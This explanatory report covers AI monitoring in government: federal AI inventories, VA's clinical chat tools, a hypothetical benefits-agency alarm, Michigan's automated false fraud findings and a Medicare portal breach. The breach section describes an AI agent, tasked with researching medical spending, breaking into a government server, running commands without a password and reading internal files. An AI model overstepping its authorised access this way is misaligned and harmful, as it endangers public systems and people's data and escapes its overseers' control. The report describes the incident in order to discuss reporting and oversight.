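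Officials at all four agencies and the Department of Commerce told the auditors that they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. Job listings also suggest a shortage. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, of which just over 1,600 mentioned AI skills. Contractors had worked on 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies reported who built them, so agencies need these experts largely to oversee contractors' work.

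### What the federal inventories show

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, though the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. For fully deployed high-impact uses, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) adds questions about risk management. One asks whether there is "a process to conduct ongoing monitoring" for harm to performance, security, privacy and civil rights. The question is multiple choice, and an agency doesn't have to state how often it checks, how many cases it looks at or what it has found.

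*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's data file for 2025, lists 3,611 uses, of which 445 are high-impact. For those 445, agencies answered the monitoring question as follows:

| Answer | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring established | 40 | 9% |
| In progress | 87 | 20% |
| No answer | 318 | 71% |

A blank answer doesn't mean "no", so the blanks don't show that 318 risky systems run unmonitored. Agencies didn't have to answer for uses still in development or on trial, and the file may lack answers they added around 3 April 2026, OMB's deadline for putting these practices in place. But uses that aren't yet deployed can't explain all the blanks, because Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required risk information.

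The answers improved around the deadline, at least on paper. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The VA had filled in the risk fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which together account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, had not posted updates.

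Waivers were very rare. The one FedScoop described exempts a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review but not from monitoring, and the Department of Energy doesn't class the tool as high-impact.

An agency doesn't need a waiver if it decides that a use is not high-impact, so a lack of waivers doesn't necessarily mean that agencies comply. Around the deadline, the Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system, and the Department of Energy removed it from two Copilot tools. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but judged not to be. Many argued that the AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision. Some of these judgements may well be right, but an outsider can't check them without knowing how staff use the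 output.

The lists are also incomplete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65 of the IRS's 126 active AI uses in June 2025 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, and its officials told GAO that they couldn't determine why earlier ones had never appeared. The count of 40 monitored uses therefore reflects only what agencies claimed about the uses they chose to list and label.

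### Clinical chat tools at Veterans Affairs

VA has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, more than any other agency, but it did not classify two widely available general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, as high-impact. Staff may use both tools with patients' health information and can copy the output into a patient's record.

VA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, raised the alarm on 15 January 2026 in a short memo, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memo found that the department's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The officials who introduced the tools had not coordinated with the service's National Center for Patient Safety.

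The full report followed in June. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) says VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised users' own responsibility. But VA did class Ambient AI Scribe as high-impact. That tool listens to appointments and drafts the notes, and staff were using the chat tools for similar work. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

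The inspectors also searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. That doesn't show that the tools are safe, because the form had no category for AI and VA couldn't tell which records a chat tool had helped to write. A doctor who notices a wrong dose in a note may not know where it came from. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a fabrication rate of 1.5% and judged that 44% of the fabrications could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If VA's tools make mistakes at a similar rate, the reporting system is missing them.

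In response to the memo, VA added a patient safety representative to the committee that assesses AI and began working with the Defense Department to add an AI category to the reporting system they share. VA aims to complete the inspectors' recommendations by April 2027, 15 months after the memo.

### From an alarm to a corrected decision

The hypothetical benefits agency tracks the share of the claims assistant's income lookups that come back empty. The share is usually 2%, but on the morning of 4 March, the figure for the previous day is close to 100% because the database team has renamed the income field.

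Someone on duty first has to triage the alarm by deciding whether it is real, how bad the fault could be and how fast the harm is growing. The counter itself may have broken, and an agency that runs many tests will get some false alarms. In this case, a few traces would confirm that the alarm is real by showing empty results for households whose income is in the database.

Officers then check the alarm by taking 20 of the previous day's claims at random and deciding them again with the correct income. If five of the 20 recommendations were wrong, the true error rate for that day is probably between 9% and 49%. Even 9% is more than four times the assistant's normal error rate of 2%, so the agency has no reason to wait for a larger sample before it acts.

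The agency must then decide whether to pause the assistant. At 15 minutes a claim, officers would need 2,500 hours to handle a day's 10,000 claims by hand, or more than 300 people working full days. Pausing it for all claims would delay payments to people who need them. The agency could instead keep the assistant running for claims that don't depend on household income and send only the rest to officers.

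The person on duty should have the authority to order a pause alone, at any hour. Restarting should require approval from a more senior official who has seen evidence that the fix works. If only a committee that meets weekly can order a pause, as many as 70,000 claims could go through before it meets. The agency also needs a contractual right to suspend the service, which the GSA's clause now provides, and a pause switch that staff have tested. Agencies report an established fail-safe for only 37 of the 445 high-impact uses in *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, although most of the other entries are blank.

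The agency should contact the integrator the same morning, at a named address that someone reads, and ask it to preserve its logs before they are routinely deleted. The fault is in the agency's own database, but the integrator can change the assistant so that it stops and refers the claim whenever a lookup returns nothing. If the cause were a new model version, the developer would need to know too, since other customers could have the same problem.

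Fixing the assistant does not correct the claims it has already handled. If the agency has complete traces, it can list every claim that had an empty lookup between the renaming and the fix, and decide those claims again. Without traces, it has to wait for appeals, which reveal few wrong approvals. VA would have the same problem with its chat tools.

The agency must then give the people affected the new decision, a plain explanation and a way to appeal. The longer this takes, the more anyone it has overpaid may have to repay. If the claimant of 3 March gets a corrected decision on 5 March, there may be nothing to pay back, but by September the agency will have six months of housing support to recover.

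### False fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency kept accusing innocent people of fraud for nearly two years despite signs that something was wrong. In October 2013, it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared benefit claims with employers' records and could find a claimant guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. MiDAS applied fixed rules and was not a language model.

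A federal appeals court described one of MiDAS's faults in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The system spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job and then truthfully claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 a week while claiming them. The system sent questionnaires to online accounts that many claimants no longer checked, and it treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

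Claimants and their lawyers complained and appealed. Some sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped fully automatic fraud findings around August of that year. It then reviewed its past cases. An early batch of 22,427 automatic findings produced the figure that people usually quote, which is that 93% were wrong. The completed review of 2017 covered more cases and gave somewhat lower figures:

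| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share in which the review found no fraud |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these come to about 44,000 false findings. The percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all unemployment claims.

Rechecking 20 cases at random, rather than 1,140, would have been enough to detect this. With 85% of automatic findings wrong, an officer would have expected to find about 17 mistakes in a sample of 20, and could have done so in the first week. Even with staff involved, there were thousands of false findings. But staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much they helped.

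Correcting the errors was also slow. The review finished two years after the automatic findings stopped, and the state did not agree to a $20 million settlement with claimants until 2022.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI told the government 83 days later. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, was not using the agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

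The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then got the server behind Medicare's statistics portal to run commands without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

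| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |

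Most of the delay occurred at OpenAI. The company found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so its records were good enough to reconstruct the agent's actions weeks later. But it then took at least 29 days to send an email. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026) and accepted that it should have responded better.

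The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, although the agency's security centre works around the clock. A call to that centre could have saved a day and a half. Services Australia seems not to have detected the intrusion before the email arrived, since its part of the timeline begins there. An alarm for unexpected new files on the portal's server might have detected the test file in June.

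Services Australia, which holds data on about 27.5 million people, had also been slow to report its own data breaches. It reported 165 breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. A privacy audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that it reported 117 of these, or 71%, at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The audit was not about AI, but it shows that an organisation can know of a problem for weeks before reporting it.

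A notice period in a contract applies only when the vendor's system is working for the agency. It would not have covered an agent that OpenAI was running for its own purposes, so a duty to report such a breach quickly would have to come from legislation. The Australian government intends to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

### Does monitoring reduce harm?

None of these audits or inventories compares the harm from similar systems with and without monitoring, which would be direct evidence of monitoring's effect. The available evidence is a few cases in which someone checked a system and then acted.

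VA retired one of the 13 systems in GAO's sample in January 2023 after such a check. The system searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, and officials decided that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. It had never entered full use, so this is evidence for testing before launch more than for runtime monitoring. Officials didn't write down what they had learned, although VA has several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

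OpenAI's retrospective review is better evidence because it led Services Australia to a vulnerability that the agency apparently hadn't known about and that someone with worse intentions could have exploited. Michigan's review cleared tens of thousands of people, but only after a lawsuit and years of harm.

Cases like these can't show how much monitoring helps. The public record probably contains too few successes, because a fault that staff catch on the first morning rarely becomes public, while one that lasts two years leads to court cases and audits. Many failures may also have gone unnoticed, such as mistakes in VA's clinical notes.

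For now, the argument for monitoring relies mostly on arithmetic. A fault that adds 200 wrong recommendations a day will produce 36,000 in six months, but only 200 if the agency catches and fixes it the next morning. The benefit depends on the agency's response as much as on the alarm. If the agency takes three months to act on the alarm, about 18,000 people still get a wrong recommendation.
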